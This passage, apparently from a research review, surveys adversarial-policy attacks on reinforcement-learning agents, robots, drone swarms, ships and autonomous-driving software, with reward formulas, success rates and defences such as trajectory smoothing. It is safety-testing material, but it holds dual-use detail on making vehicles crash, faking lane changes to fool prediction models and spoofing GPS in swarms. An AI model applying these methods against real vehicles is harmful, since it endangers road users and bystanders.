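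They also recorded the activations inside the victims' networks, which are the intermediate values a network computes between observation and action. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from 20,000 time steps of play against a normal opponent, then used it to calculate how probable the activations against other opponents were. The adversary produced the least probable activations. But the randomly moving opponent produced activations that were only slightly more probable, and it almost never won in You Shall Not Pass. Unusual activations may be part of how the adversary wins, but they are not enough to make a victim lose. In Sumo Humans, even some normal opponents produced activations as improbable as random movement did, so an alarm triggered by unusual activations would probably also go off during ordinary games.

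### Retraining the victims

An obvious response is fine-tuning, which means training the victim further against the adversary that beat it. After fine-tuning, the runner in You Shall Not Pass lost to that adversary only about 10% of the time, but it had lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. A second runner, fine-tuned against both the adversary and the normal blocker, resisted the adversary about as well and did better against the normal blocker. The normal blocker still beat it in 57% of games, up from 48% in the same set of tests before fine-tuning.

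Gleave and colleagues then froze the fine-tuned runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, and they also beat the original runner. They used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner up. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have removed one kind of confusion but left the runner vulnerable to physical obstruction. The researchers thought a larger version of the defence, with a growing pool of varied opponents, was promising.

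Each successful adversary also gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If an adversary gains 30 points over the value of the game, the victim's exploitability is at least 30 points, and a better search could find an adversary that gains more.

### A person across the road

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) found that a single walking figure is enough to confuse a robot, even without the many-jointed body used in the humanoid games. In the simulation, a robot must carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks about on the other side of a road. Neither can cross, so the human can't touch the robot or block its way, and the human's movements are irrelevant to the robot's task. The robot observes the exact positions of everything in the scene and how many boxes each of them is holding.

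The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, so two boxes are worth 6 points. It loses 0.005 points at every time step, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps. Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a simulated human who took random actions, and all five scored close to the maximum. They then fixed each robot's policy and trained three adversarial humans against it, rewarding them for lowering the robot's score. Average scores fell by as much as 126%. A fall of more than 100% is possible because a robot that does nothing for a whole episode ends with minus 2.5 points. In a typical failure, the human loitered near a corner of the map, and the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed still until time ran out.

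Some adversaries also worked against robots they had not trained against. One robot's average score dropped by 6.05 points when it faced an adversary trained against a different robot, and in some pairings such an adversary did more damage than the one trained against that robot. An attacker may therefore not need access to the exact policy. However, the five robots shared an architecture, a task and a training procedure, and differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, so they were more alike than two companies' vehicles would be.

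Lim and Soh then changed the human in the robots' training. The original human chose a random action at every step, so it tended to stay around the same area. The new one picked a direction and kept to it for 5 to 15 steps before choosing another. Four of the six possible actions are moves, so over 500 steps the original human makes about 333 random moves. By a rough calculation that ignores walls, it typically ends up about √333, or 18, step-lengths from the start. The new human walks about 50 straight stretches averaging ten steps each and typically ends up about 74 step-lengths away. Robots trained with the new human averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 points in every pairing, and the adversarial effect was no longer apparent.

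These results suggest why the attacks worked. The robot's network multiplies each observed number by learned weights, and the simplest way to ignore the human would be to set the weights on the human's position to zero, but training left them above zero. While the human stayed in familiar places, later layers could presumably cancel out their contributions, so the robot was never penalised for them. When the human went somewhere rarely visited during training, the contributions no longer cancelled and the robot chose the wrong action. More varied training would have exposed the problem earlier. The weights stayed above zero even in the robots that resisted attack, which fits the idea that those robots had learned to handle the human's position correctly rather than ignore it.

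Lim and Soh offer a similar explanation only as a hypothesis and say the precise mechanism is unknown. They also don't say clearly whether they trained new adversaries against the improved robots, which is an important omission given what happened to the fine-tuned runners. Still, their result casts doubt on the idea that the number of inputs an adversary controls matters most, because their human controlled little more than two coordinates. Gaps in what the victim encountered during training seem to be a better explanation, and a large number of inputs may matter mainly because it leaves more gaps.

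Some evidence from robots that move through crowds supports the same conclusion. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, added systematic deviations to the simulated pedestrians that a robot trained with. They also added features to its network for estimating how unpredictable each person was, and rewarded it for responding well. In the most difficult cases, collisions fell by 82%, with similar travel times. They made all three changes together, so the varied pedestrians may account for only part of the improvement. The pedestrians were also only erratic, and a delivery robot that copes with erratic people might still have trouble with someone who has practised stopping it.

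### An adversary inside the team

Robots that work together have a further weakness, because each has learned to take its teammates' movements into account. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) put one adversary into a team of robots and trained it to lead the others into failing together. An attacker might gain this position by hijacking a robot or by legitimately joining a shared system. The adversary can't alter what the other robots observe, and it doesn't know their network weights or rewards.

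The method adds two learned components to the adversary's training. A prediction network estimates each teammate's next action from the current state and everyone's current actions. A second learning agent, which Li and colleagues call an oracle, proposes an action for each teammate that would hurt the team most in the long run. The adversary's reward is then

r = r_adv + λI,

where r_adv is the reward for the team's failure, I measures how closely the predicted actions match the oracle's proposals, and λ sets how much that influence counts. A common measure of influence, mutual information, would not have worked well here. It also rises when the adversary adapts its own behaviour to its teammates, which makes their actions easier to predict without changing them, so Li and colleagues removed that part of it. After training, the adversary acts on its own observations without the oracle.

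In simulation, the method did better than earlier attacks on 10 of 12 tasks. In one battle from the video game StarCraft II, the adversary's movements split its team into groups that reached the enemy at different times. Each surviving unit still moved and shot normally, but the team no longer coordinated, firing at scattered targets instead of concentrating on one enemy at a time.

Li and colleagues then tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots, called e-puck2s, whose task was to gather in one place in an indoor arena. Both the nine victims and the adversary had trained in simulation, and the researchers ran each method ten times with the policies frozen. Under four earlier kinds of attack, including that of Gleave and colleagues, the adversary drove away and the victims gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine victims joined the adversary instead of the group.

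Li and colleagues describe this as the first real-world evaluation of an adversarial policy. The adversary's average reward was 5.43 higher than under the best earlier method, and the improvement over every earlier method was statistically significant. However, the reward is the distance between all the robots, so an adversary can earn some of it just by driving away. The lured robot is better evidence that the adversary's behaviour misled a physical machine. Even so, the effect was modest, since eight of the nine victims still completed their task, and slow robots gathering on a floor face far less time pressure than cars in traffic.

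### Evasion that looks like deception

A victim can also lose because its opponent is hard to beat. In *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the victims are a team of simulated predators chasing faster prey on a flat map, and the attacker controls the prey. The attacker often sees only some of the predators, so Ma and colleagues trained a separate policy for each number of predators in view. They also used data from one situation to help train the policies for similar ones. Depending on what limited the attacker's view, the predators' average performance fell to between 52% and 59% of its normal level.

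The prey mostly fled to the edge of the map at top speed and then dodged, which suggests a less subtle attack than the one described in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to AI systems with physical bodies. The survey describes the attack as exploiting limited visibility to create deceptive interactions. The attack worked even when the prey could see no predators, as one would expect if running to the edge is a good strategy against anyone slower. The baseline was also easy to beat, because the normal prey moved in a straight line until it hit something. The predators' activations differed sharply from those in normal play, but without a masking test it is hard to tell how much of the decline in their performance came from confusion and how much from the prey's speed.

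In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained one drone to catch another in a net while the other learned to evade it. Both drones lost points for leaving the arena. The evader could quickly learn to stay close to the walls, where the pursuer held back to avoid crossing the boundary, so the researchers penalised the evader for going near them. The evader learned this tactic through ordinary training, without anyone setting out to attack the pursuer. It exploited a safety rule that made its opponent cautious in a particular place, much as a pedestrian can shelter in the space that a car must keep clear.

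The two drones also adapted to each other in repeated cycles. The pursuer became too specialised against a predictable evader, lost its advantage when the evader improved, and then found a new way to catch it. *AgilePE* (2026) uses a varied pool of earlier opponents to try to make this kind of training more stable, much as Gleave and colleagues had proposed. Both projects moved policies from simulation to real drones. A drone that succeeds against the opponents in its training pool may still be exploitable. Testing this requires freezing its policy and training a new opponent against it.

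### Swarms and ships

Attacks through movement also work against robots whose behaviour wasn't learned. In *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020) simulated drones that spread out to guard a perimeter, each following the same decentralised movement algorithm. A hostile swarm exploited that algorithm and captured between 6% and 23% of the perimeter.

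Yao and Dash (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, study a mixed case. The attacker sends false GPS signals to one drone, which moves off course, and other drones veer and collide as they react to it. Only the first drone is spoofed. Its neighbours are responding to its actual position, so protecting a drone's own receiver would not help it once a neighbour has been deceived. One of their search tools found such weaknesses in 48.8% of attempts on average against a popular swarm algorithm. That figure measures how well the tool searches, not how often a swarm would crash. The same tool found no weaknesses in swarms whose drones were connected differently, but a second tool succeeded with all the algorithms tested.

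Ships are closer to road vehicles, because they too must avoid others whose intentions they can't observe. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that steers two simulated ships so that a third, which has an automatic collision-avoidance system, collides. It caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. When the researchers changed the avoidance system to turn left instead of right, the success rate fell to 19%. Further training with both versions raised it to 55%.

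The fall to 19% shows that the attackers had learned how one particular system responds, but not that they had confused it. The training rewarded them for steering towards an interception, and in some of the failed attempts they were too slow or too far away to reach the victim. Even an excellent captain may be unable to avoid a collision when two other ships are trying to ram theirs. Sitorus and colleagues discouraged abrupt turns to keep the attackers' paths plausible, but they did not compare the victim with a competent reference captain, so an unknown share of the 68 collisions may have been unavoidable.

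### Larger effects on real machines, by other means

The clearest physical result for an adversary's behaviour is therefore one robot in nine leaving its group. Researchers have obtained stronger effects on real machines with methods that give the attacker more control. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports an attack that drove a real robot vehicle off its track in 17 of 19 segments. The attacker altered the processed camera and motion data that the driving policy received, which another road user could not access. In a related comparison, random changes of the same size caused no exits in nine segments, so the exits depended on the careful choice of changes.

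An attacker can also put a misleading object in view. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes cubes and cylinders with computed surface textures that misled a real robot's camera-based policy. The objects were slightly less effective than in simulation because of differences in lighting, shadows and print quality. Attacks that rely on behaviour must also work outside simulation, where the attacker has the added difficulty of reproducing a sequence of movements while the victim reacts. Li and colleagues managed this with small robots in a controlled arena. Their success makes physical attacks of this kind more plausible against larger machines, but gives little indication of how well they would work.

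### Why a win rate is not a crash rate

If a fleet meets A adversaries per million miles and each encounter has probability p of causing an avoidable failure, the expected number of such failures is A × p per million miles. The researchers put an adversary into every trial of these experiments, so the results can't be used to estimate A. If p were 0.86, a fleet that met one adversary per million miles would have about one failure per million miles, and a fleet that met a thousand would have about 860.

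The 86% cannot be used as p either, because it measures how often one runner fell in one game, against the best of several trained opponents. The runner's network was small and had no separate planner or emergency check. The opponent lost nothing by throwing itself to the ground, whereas a driver who provokes a crash may be hurt. The opponent also practiced against the runner for 20 million steps. At ten decisions a second, that much practice would take about 23 days of continuous driving beside the same robotaxi, although an attacker with a good copy of the software could do it on a computer.

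The experiments are much better evidence about causes. One repeatable failure refutes the claim that a policy is safe because it performs well against its training opponents, and masking can show whether what the victim observed caused the failure. Developers could run the same test on a driving policy in simulation. They would leave the drifting car's actual path unchanged, give the victim the track of a car that holds its lane, and see whether the needless braking stops.

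## Driving simulators with trained attackers

Researchers can train an attacking car in a driving simulator against a victim whose policy is frozen, much as Gleave and colleagues trained their humanoid robots. The attacker trains over thousands of short drives, called episodes. At each step, it typically observes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, chooses an action such as braking or changing lane, and receives a reward.

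An attacker rewarded for any crash may learn to ram the victim. Much of the work since 2018 has therefore focused on designing the reward and restricting what the attacker may do, so that the remaining crashes are ones the victim could have avoided.

### Rewarding the crash alone

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an attacking car in TORCS, a racing simulator. They proposed three possible aims for such a car: hitting the victim, making the victim hit something else, or steering the victim onto a path of the attacker's choosing. They tested only the first. The attacker's reward at each step was

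R = 200η − d,

where η is 1 if the two cars collide and 0 otherwise, and d is the distance between them.

One victim had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, and the other was a programmed racing bot. Over 100 runs, the attacker took an average of 51 seconds to hit the learned policy and 22 seconds to hit the bot. It also needed nearly twice as many training episodes against the learned policy, which Behzadan and Munir judged more resilient.

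*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) objected that in the published examples the attacker came up from behind at high speed. The victim could hardly have escaped, and the attacker would have been to blame. If most of the collisions were like that, the times may partly reflect how predictable each victim's path was and are poor evidence of how well either victim avoids crashes.

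In *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated pedestrian who walks at a constant speed and chooses only a direction. The car cannot steer, and it brakes only when the pedestrian is already in the road and close by. The pedestrian gets a small reward for approaching the car and a small penalty for moving away. On impact, the reward is ten times the change in the pedestrian's momentum (mass times velocity), which the researchers use to measure how lethal the collision is.

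The trained pedestrian stayed on the pavement until the car was near, which delayed its braking, and then turned to meet it head-on. The average momentum change was 474 kg·m/s, compared with 286 for a pedestrian trained with a fixed bonus for any collision and 376 for one that followed a social force model, which represents a walker's motives as physical forces.

Some of that increase comes from the final turn, because a person walking into an oncoming car adds their own speed to the impact whatever the car does. The reward has no term for fault, and even an attentive driver might not stop for someone who steps out so late. Few real attackers would want to maximise their own injuries. But the experiment does expose one avoidable weakness, because the car ignored a pedestrian lingering at the kerb when a careful driver might have slowed down.

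More recent work has improved the search for crashes without necessarily checking who caused them. *Vulnerability-aware and Curiosity-driven Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Policy for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker designed to avoid exploiting the same weakness over and over. An extra network estimates how well the victim is likely to do from the current situation, and the attacker learns to create situations where that estimate is low. The attacker also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. To measure novelty, one network learns to copy the outputs of a second, randomly generated network, and a large error suggests that the attacker has seldom met the situation.

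This method reached high crash rates with one attacker and one victim at three kinds of junction, even in a case where some simpler methods failed to learn an attack. Two older algorithms did slightly better at one junction. To check realism, Cai and colleagues compared the types of crash with those that occurred when the other car moved at random, their stand-in for natural driving. People don't drive at random, so this is weak evidence that the crashes were plausible. Crash rates also don't measure whether the victim could have avoided the crashes.

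### Giving the attacker something to lose

Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, gave each attacking car a journey of its own to complete. Its reward was

r = r_personal + α r_adv,

where r_personal is for driving well, such as arriving safely and early, r_adv is for making the victim fail, and α sets how much the attack counts. A car that rams the victim loses some of its personal reward. The choice of α matters a great deal: if it is too large, ramming pays again, and if it is too small, the attackers may just drive to their destinations.

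Wachi's victim followed fixed rules, and the attackers learned only at the end of an episode whether it had failed. With several attackers, it was also unclear which had caused the failure. Wachi's method therefore reruns the episode with one attacker at a time, then with pairs, and so on, to find which cars can make the victim fail alone or together. Those cars share the reward, most of which goes to the actions they took near the victim. Ten attackers would need ten single-car reruns and up to 45 reruns with pairs, so Wachi keeps the groups small, reasoning that most accidents involve only a few cars.

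In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella started the attacker as a copy of the victim, which could already drive on a motorway. They kept the copy's reward for speed and lane choice, removed its penalty for collisions, and added rewards for approaching and hitting the victim. An episode ended as soon as the victim overtook the attacker, so the attacker could not learn to run into the victim from behind.

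This attacker caused significantly more collisions than one that acted at random, so random behavior by the car in front doesn't fully explain the victim's crashes. However, both cars started at random positions, and a few collisions may have been hard to avoid if they started close together.

Liu and colleagues criticised Wachi's approach for the opposite reason, arguing that rewarding attackers for good driving restricts them too much and rules out many crashes that would be the victim's fault. Researchers still study attackers of rule-based drivers. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one and measures its effect as a drop in cumulative reward, which does not show who was at fault.

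### Limiting how the attacker may move

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden restricted the attacker's movements directly. Two cars drive along a straight motorway, with the attacker in front and the victim behind. The attacker observes the victim's speed and acceleration, the difference between their speeds, and the time headway, which is the gap divided by the victim's speed. It chooses only its own acceleration, 25 times a second. If h is the headway in seconds, its reward is

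R = min(1/h, 100),

so it earns more as the gap closes. The researchers capped its braking at 6 m/s² and kept its speed within a range typical of motorways.

Both victims were neural networks that controlled only speed, with a target headway of two seconds. One was trained by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning. Each ran for 50,000 episodes of up to five minutes. The imitation policy crashed 11,227 times, or in 22.5% of episodes, and the reinforcement-learning policy crashed 16 times. These totals include episodes in which the attackers were still learning, so they probably understate how often a fully trained attacker could make the imitation policy crash.

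The limits seem to have made the crashes avoidable. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as the rules allow, from the highest permitted speed (35 m/s) to the lowest (12 m/s), on a road so slippery that the victim can brake at only 3.9 m/s². If the victim starts two seconds behind, the gap is 70 metres. By a rough calculation, a victim that reacts within half a second would lose about 35 metres of that gap before slowing to the front car's speed.

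Kuutti and colleagues also identified the imitation policy's mistake. It sped up whenever its headway exceeded two seconds, even if the car in front was already slowing down. Attackers from separate training runs exploited this in different ways, but each braked only after the victim had started accelerating towards it.

Earlier tests had missed the flaw. Both policies had driven for ten simulated hours behind a car with hand-written movements, including emergency manoeuvres, and neither had crashed. The imitation policy had looked safer, because its headway never fell below 1.7 seconds, while the other policy's fell to 1.1. This is good evidence that a trained attacker can reverse the safety ranking from ordinary tests, at least for the simple task of following a car. *ARC* (2021) reuses the method and limits the attacker so that every collision is preventable.

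On a road with several lanes, an attacker has many more ways to cause a crash, and limits that rule out unavoidable crashes are harder to write. Liu and colleagues used penalties instead of limits. Their attackers gained 10 points when the victim hit anything, but lost 10.5 for changing lanes or for accelerating or braking too sharply. An attacker that swerved into the victim therefore lost slightly more points than it gained, apart from a small extra reward based on distance.

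They tested four driving policies. Two used value iteration, which calculates the best action for each of a finite list of situations. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning and are named after their training algorithms, D3QN and PPO. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Victim's policy | Motorway, one attacker | Motorway, three attackers | Merging, one attacker | Merging, three attackers |
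|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 48% | 73% | 20% | 88% |
| Robust value iteration | 47% | 85% | 32% | 90% |
| D3QN | 14% | 58% | 7% | 31% |
| PPO | 2% | 4% | 0% | 4% |

In one attack on the D3QN policy, one car drove in front of the victim and another beside it. The victim crashed while trying to overtake between them, when a competent driver would have waited. The attackers also learned to work together. At a merge, one held its position ahead of the victim while another joined the road, which prompted the victim to change lanes into a third vehicle.

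The value-iteration policies were much easier to defeat, and an attacker often only had to drive close by in the next lane. Liu and colleagues explain that these policies rely on coarse approximations and often change lanes dangerously. The policies' high crash rates therefore mainly reflect poor driving, and the comparison doesn't include their crash rate in traffic without attackers. The penalties also control only what the attackers do. The researchers judged example crashes to be the victim's fault, but they report no independent check of the rest.

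### Assigning fault after the crash

Zhang and colleagues, in their study of socially acceptable perturbations, let the attacker move freely and judged each crash by a simplified version of the RSS rules. The victim had learned to drive on a simulated three-lane motorway. It observed its own lane position and speed and the relative positions and speeds of six nearby vehicles, and chose one of 12 actions every second. A separate safety check could replace an unsafe choice. The attacker trained for 100,000 episodes. It could also observe the victim's current action, and lost 0.05 points at each step, which encouraged it to cause a crash quickly.

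The researchers then tested the victim for a million episodes of up to 200 seconds, with one attacker and with none, in traffic of 10, 15 or 20 cars. In the table, a car "tried to avoid" the crash if it braked hard or abandoned its lane change just before impact.

| Cars | Attacker | Victim at fault, did not try to avoid | Victim at fault, tried to avoid | Other car at fault, tried to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
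| 10 | None | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| 10 | One | 821 | 351 | 657 |
| 15 | None | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| 15 | One | 500 | 255 | 448 |
| 20 | None | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 20 | One | 473 | 204 | 598 |

In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues count the crashes in the last column as the victim's, although their own definitions assign them to the other car. Even without that column, crashes that were the victim's fault rose from 51 to 1,172 in the lightest traffic and more than tenfold in the heavier traffic. The attacker still rarely succeeded, since the listed crashes occurred in well under 1% of episodes.

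With an attacker present, the victim was at fault in 2,604 crashes, and 2,408 of these were with the attacker. The attacker seldom caused the victim to hit a third car, although its reward allowed for that.

In 1,073 of the victim's 2,604 failures, the victim and another car moved into the middle lane at the same moment from opposite sides. Zhang and colleagues consider both cars responsible but, following Chinese traffic law, assign most of the blame to the car on the left. Under a different rule, these cases, about two-fifths of the total, might not count as the victim's failures. An attentive driver would often notice the other car starting to move across and pull back, but a policy that decides only once a second may not have been able to react in time.

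A victim's own training can contribute to a crash. In one case, the victim was partway through a lane change, with one car ahead and another coming up behind, and could either hit the car in front or be hit from the rear. Its training had penalised every collision by the same 2 points, regardless of blame, so both outcomes carried the same penalty. It abandoned the lane change and drove into the car in front.

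Zhang and colleagues attribute this choice to a reward that did not account for who was at fault. With a larger penalty for crashes it caused, the victim would presumably have braked and been hit from behind, which would have shifted the blame without preventing a collision. If every option led to a crash by then, the avoidable mistake came earlier, when the victim got itself trapped between the two cars. That mistake cannot be found by looking only at the last moment before impact.

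### An attacker with no reward for collisions

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) used CARLA, a more realistic simulator of city driving. Two victims and one attacker met at a T-junction, and each car drove using only a small image from its front camera. The researchers trained two versions of the attacker, and both earned points for progress and speed. The collision-seeking version also earned 5 points for a collision and 0.05 for leaving its lane or the road. The off-road version earned the same 0.05 but nothing for collisions.

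The off-road attacker did more damage. The table gives error rates averaged over 50 test episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a slash between the two victims' figures.

| Error by the victims | No attacker | Collision-seeking attacker | Off-road attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting another car | 0 / 0 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.40 |
| Hitting another object | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0 / 0.15 | 0.65 / 0.28 |
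| Steering off the road or out of lane | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.91 / 0.97 |

The victims also hit each other, and when the off-road attacker was present, the first collision came after about 14 seconds on average. Sharif and Marijan think the attacker's unusual driving gave the victims' cameras natural but misleading views. If so, the effect resembles that of the simulated blocker that won by lying on the ground.

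The evidence for this explanation is weak. The victims had trained for only 610 episodes, and one of them often left its lane even without an attacker. They seem never to have encountered a third car in training, and the experiment did not test them with an ordinary one, so they might have driven badly near any extra vehicle. The comparison between the attackers is also uneven, because episodes with the collision-seeking attacker ended early after a crash, leaving less time for further errors. Neither attacker's reward depended on who was at fault. Replacing the attacker with a normally driven car, or removing it from the victims' camera images, would help show how much of the damage came from the attacker's behaviour.

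### Adversarial traffic against end-to-end models

Most of these victims were small policies that received exact positions and speeds. UniAD and VAD, two research models published in 2023, are closer to the end-to-end models in newer vehicles because they plan a path from camera images. But they learned from real photographs, and conventional simulator graphics look too different to test them fairly. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore connects a traffic simulator to an image generator. The generator draws realistic camera views of the simulated scene, the model plans a path from them, and the simulator moves the car and passes the new scene back to the generator.

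The attacking cars do not learn by trial and error. Each of 500 segments of real traffic, taken from a public Waymo dataset, runs twice. In the first run, the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements while the platform records the victim's path. A prediction model trained on real traffic then proposes 32 paths for one neighbouring car, and the platform gives each a score:

score = p × c^w × e^(−kJ).

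p is the probability that the prediction model assigns to the path, and c is larger the sooner the path would meet the victim's recorded path. J measures jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration), and w and k are weights. In the second run, the neighbour follows the path with the highest score. An improbable or jerky path scores poorly even if it would cause an early crash.

| Measure (0 to 1) | UniAD, normal traffic | UniAD, adversarial traffic | VAD, normal traffic | VAD, adversarial traffic |
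|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments completed | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Share of route completed | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Overall driving score | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Both models completed only about half as many segments in adversarial traffic. They stayed on the road as well as before, so they did not break down generally, as Sharif and Marijan's victims did. Their collision-avoidance scores fell from 0.89 to 0.55 for UniAD and from 0.85 to 0.57 for VAD. In an example at a junction, UniAD began to swerve away but still crashed, while VAD took no evasive action.

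Geng and colleagues attribute these failures to the other car's behaviour, not to the quality of the images. Their explanation is partly supported by the use of generated images in both conditions. However, UniAD's score for detecting objects was about half as high on generated images as on real ones, and missing a car may do little harm in ordinary traffic but cause a crash when that car cuts in. The models are also poor stand-ins for a commercial robotaxi, because even in normal traffic they failed to complete 13% and 19% of the segments, which human drivers had presumably driven without trouble.

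The score keeps the attacking paths plausible but has no term for fault. The attacks included cut-ins, sudden braking and conflicts at junctions, and some might have made any driver crash. They were mild in one respect, because the neighbour's path was fixed before the second run and did not adapt if the victim slowed down. Fixed paths would also make it fairly easy to add a reference driver, who could take over from the victim shortly before each conflict and face the same movement by the neighbour. Crashes that the reference driver avoided would count as avoidable failures by the victim.

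## Tests of prediction models and complete driving software

Software that can drive a real car has many more parts that may fail than most of the victims in these simulator experiments. Robotaxi companies keep their software private, so outside researchers mostly test open-source systems. Apollo is a full driving stack from Baidu, a Chinese company that also runs robotaxis. Autoware is another full stack, which the US Department of Transportation has used in its fleet of automated vehicles. Openpilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

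In tests of this software, cars have braked for a lane change that never happened, driven straight on at a bend, and stopped for boxes beside an empty lane. Researchers have also made cars with a simpler cruise controller crash into each other behind an attacker who drove away unharmed.

### A lane change that never came

In their 2022 study of trajectory prediction, Zhang and colleagues first attacked prediction models on their own. These models use the last two or three seconds of a car's movement to forecast its path over the next three to six. The researchers took recordings of real traffic and searched for the small shifts in one car's positions that made the forecast most wrong.

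An attacker who wants to fake a lane change to the left needs the forecast to be wrong in that direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the error as

D = (1/n) Σ (p_k − s_k) · r_k,

where n is the number of future moments in the forecast, p_k is the predicted position at moment k, s_k is the position the car actually reaches, and r_k is an arrow of length 1 pointing the way the attacker wants. They ran separate searches for errors to the left, to the right, ahead and behind, and two more for the plain distance between forecast and reality.

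Two limits kept the paths drivable. The car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration had to stay within three standard deviations of the average in the recordings. No position could move by more than 1 metre, the space on each side of a 1.7-metre-wide car centred in a 3.7-metre lane. If a shift Δ broke either limit, the program scaled it down to θΔ, using the largest θ between 0 and 1 that satisfied both.

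Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, and one model again with map data, which made ten pairings. The attacks raised the average error of the forecasts by 167% and the error at the final predicted position by 150%. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast moved by more than 1.85 metres on average, which is half a lane's width. They chose that threshold because the last predicted position would then probably be in another lane. But they appear to have also applied it to errors along the lane, where half a lane's width has no special meaning, so fewer than 62.2% of the attacks may have faked a lane change.

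These figures also describe a single forecast, whereas a vehicle makes several every second. Misleading the vehicle for longer is harder because one path must cause an error in every forecast. On one of the urban datasets, 53.6% of errors exceeded half a lane when the attack targeted one forecast, and 22% did when it targeted every forecast for three seconds. Even with shifts of at most 20 centimetres, 27% of errors in a single forecast exceeded half a lane.

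A black-box search did about as well as a white-box one, so keeping a model's design secret is weak protection if an attacker can query the model freely. The attacker has to guess where other road users will be a few seconds later, but using guesses instead of their true positions preserved 95% of the effect. The attack is weaker if the attacker can query only a different model. Paths developed against one model increased another's error in about 90% of cases, but on Trajectron++, the model with the richest inputs, they caused only about a sixth of the error they had caused on the original model.

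Trajectron++ was the most accurate model in normal traffic on all three datasets, but under attack a simpler model called FQA did better on two of them. FQA relies mainly on a car's last two positions, so shifting the earlier ones has little effect on its predictions. Ranking models by their accuracy in normal traffic can therefore place a more vulnerable model first. Adding a map to Trajectron++ cut its error under attack by 31%, presumably because the attacker cannot change the lane positions.

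### From a bad forecast to a hard brake

The motorway example of the drifting car resembles a case analysed in detail by Zhang and colleagues. The attacker drives alongside the victim and never strays more than half a metre from a normal path. The average leftward error in the attacker's predicted path grew from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, which is less than half a lane but enough to make that path cross the victim's. Under planning rules like Apollo's, the victim would try to stop before the crossing point. This would require a deceleration of 12 m/s², which few cars can achieve even on a dry road.

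They then ran an attack of this kind against the complete Apollo 6.0 software in a simulator. Apollo's prediction model wrongly forecast a lane change, and the car braked. This is better evidence of danger than the error figures because the false forecast changed how the car drove. However, it was a single case and doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

The same method can hide a real manoeuvre. In another case, the attacker changed lanes along a path that made the model predict the attacker would go straight, and the victim recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds late.

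Zhang and colleagues noticed that the adversarial paths speed up and slow down unusually often. Their defence smooths the path before the model sees it, replacing each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours:

s′_k = (s_{k−1} + s_k + s_{k+1}) / 3.

Smoothing reduces a momentary 60-centimetre sideways jerk to 20 centimetres and leaves steady motion in a straight line unchanged. It also barely alters a gradual lane change, as it should, but this means an attacker can get past the defence with a smooth path. The path that hid the lane change was smooth, and the defence did not help against it.

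The most effective defence combined smoothing with retraining on data that included randomly shifted paths. It cut the error under attack by 28% according to the paper's summary, or 26% according to its detailed results, but raised the error in normal traffic by 11%. The test was fair because the attacker knew about the defence. Attacks had more than tripled the average error of undefended models on the dataset used. By a rough calculation, the defended models' error under attack was still about two and a half times that of undefended models in normal traffic. In the braking case, the required deceleration fell from 12 to 6 m/s², which is still hard braking.

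Smoothing without retraining worked less well. It cut the error under attack by 13% but raised the error without an attack by 28%. The researchers also tried smoothing only the paths with suspiciously variable acceleration. Their detector caught 88% of adversarial paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones, too many for it to safely trigger anything more drastic than smoothing.

### A bend hidden for a second

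*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) describes Acero, a program that searches for lawful manoeuvres that make a self-driving car fail. The researchers ran it against openpilot and Autoware in CARLA, a city-driving simulator.

Acero places seven limits on the attacking car. It must obey signals and signs, keep to the correct side of the road, and never brake and accelerate at the same time. It may use no more than 60% of full throttle, braking or steering, which rules out slamming on the brakes in front of the victim. It must not hit anyone, and it must keep a safe distance when following another vehicle and when changing lanes.

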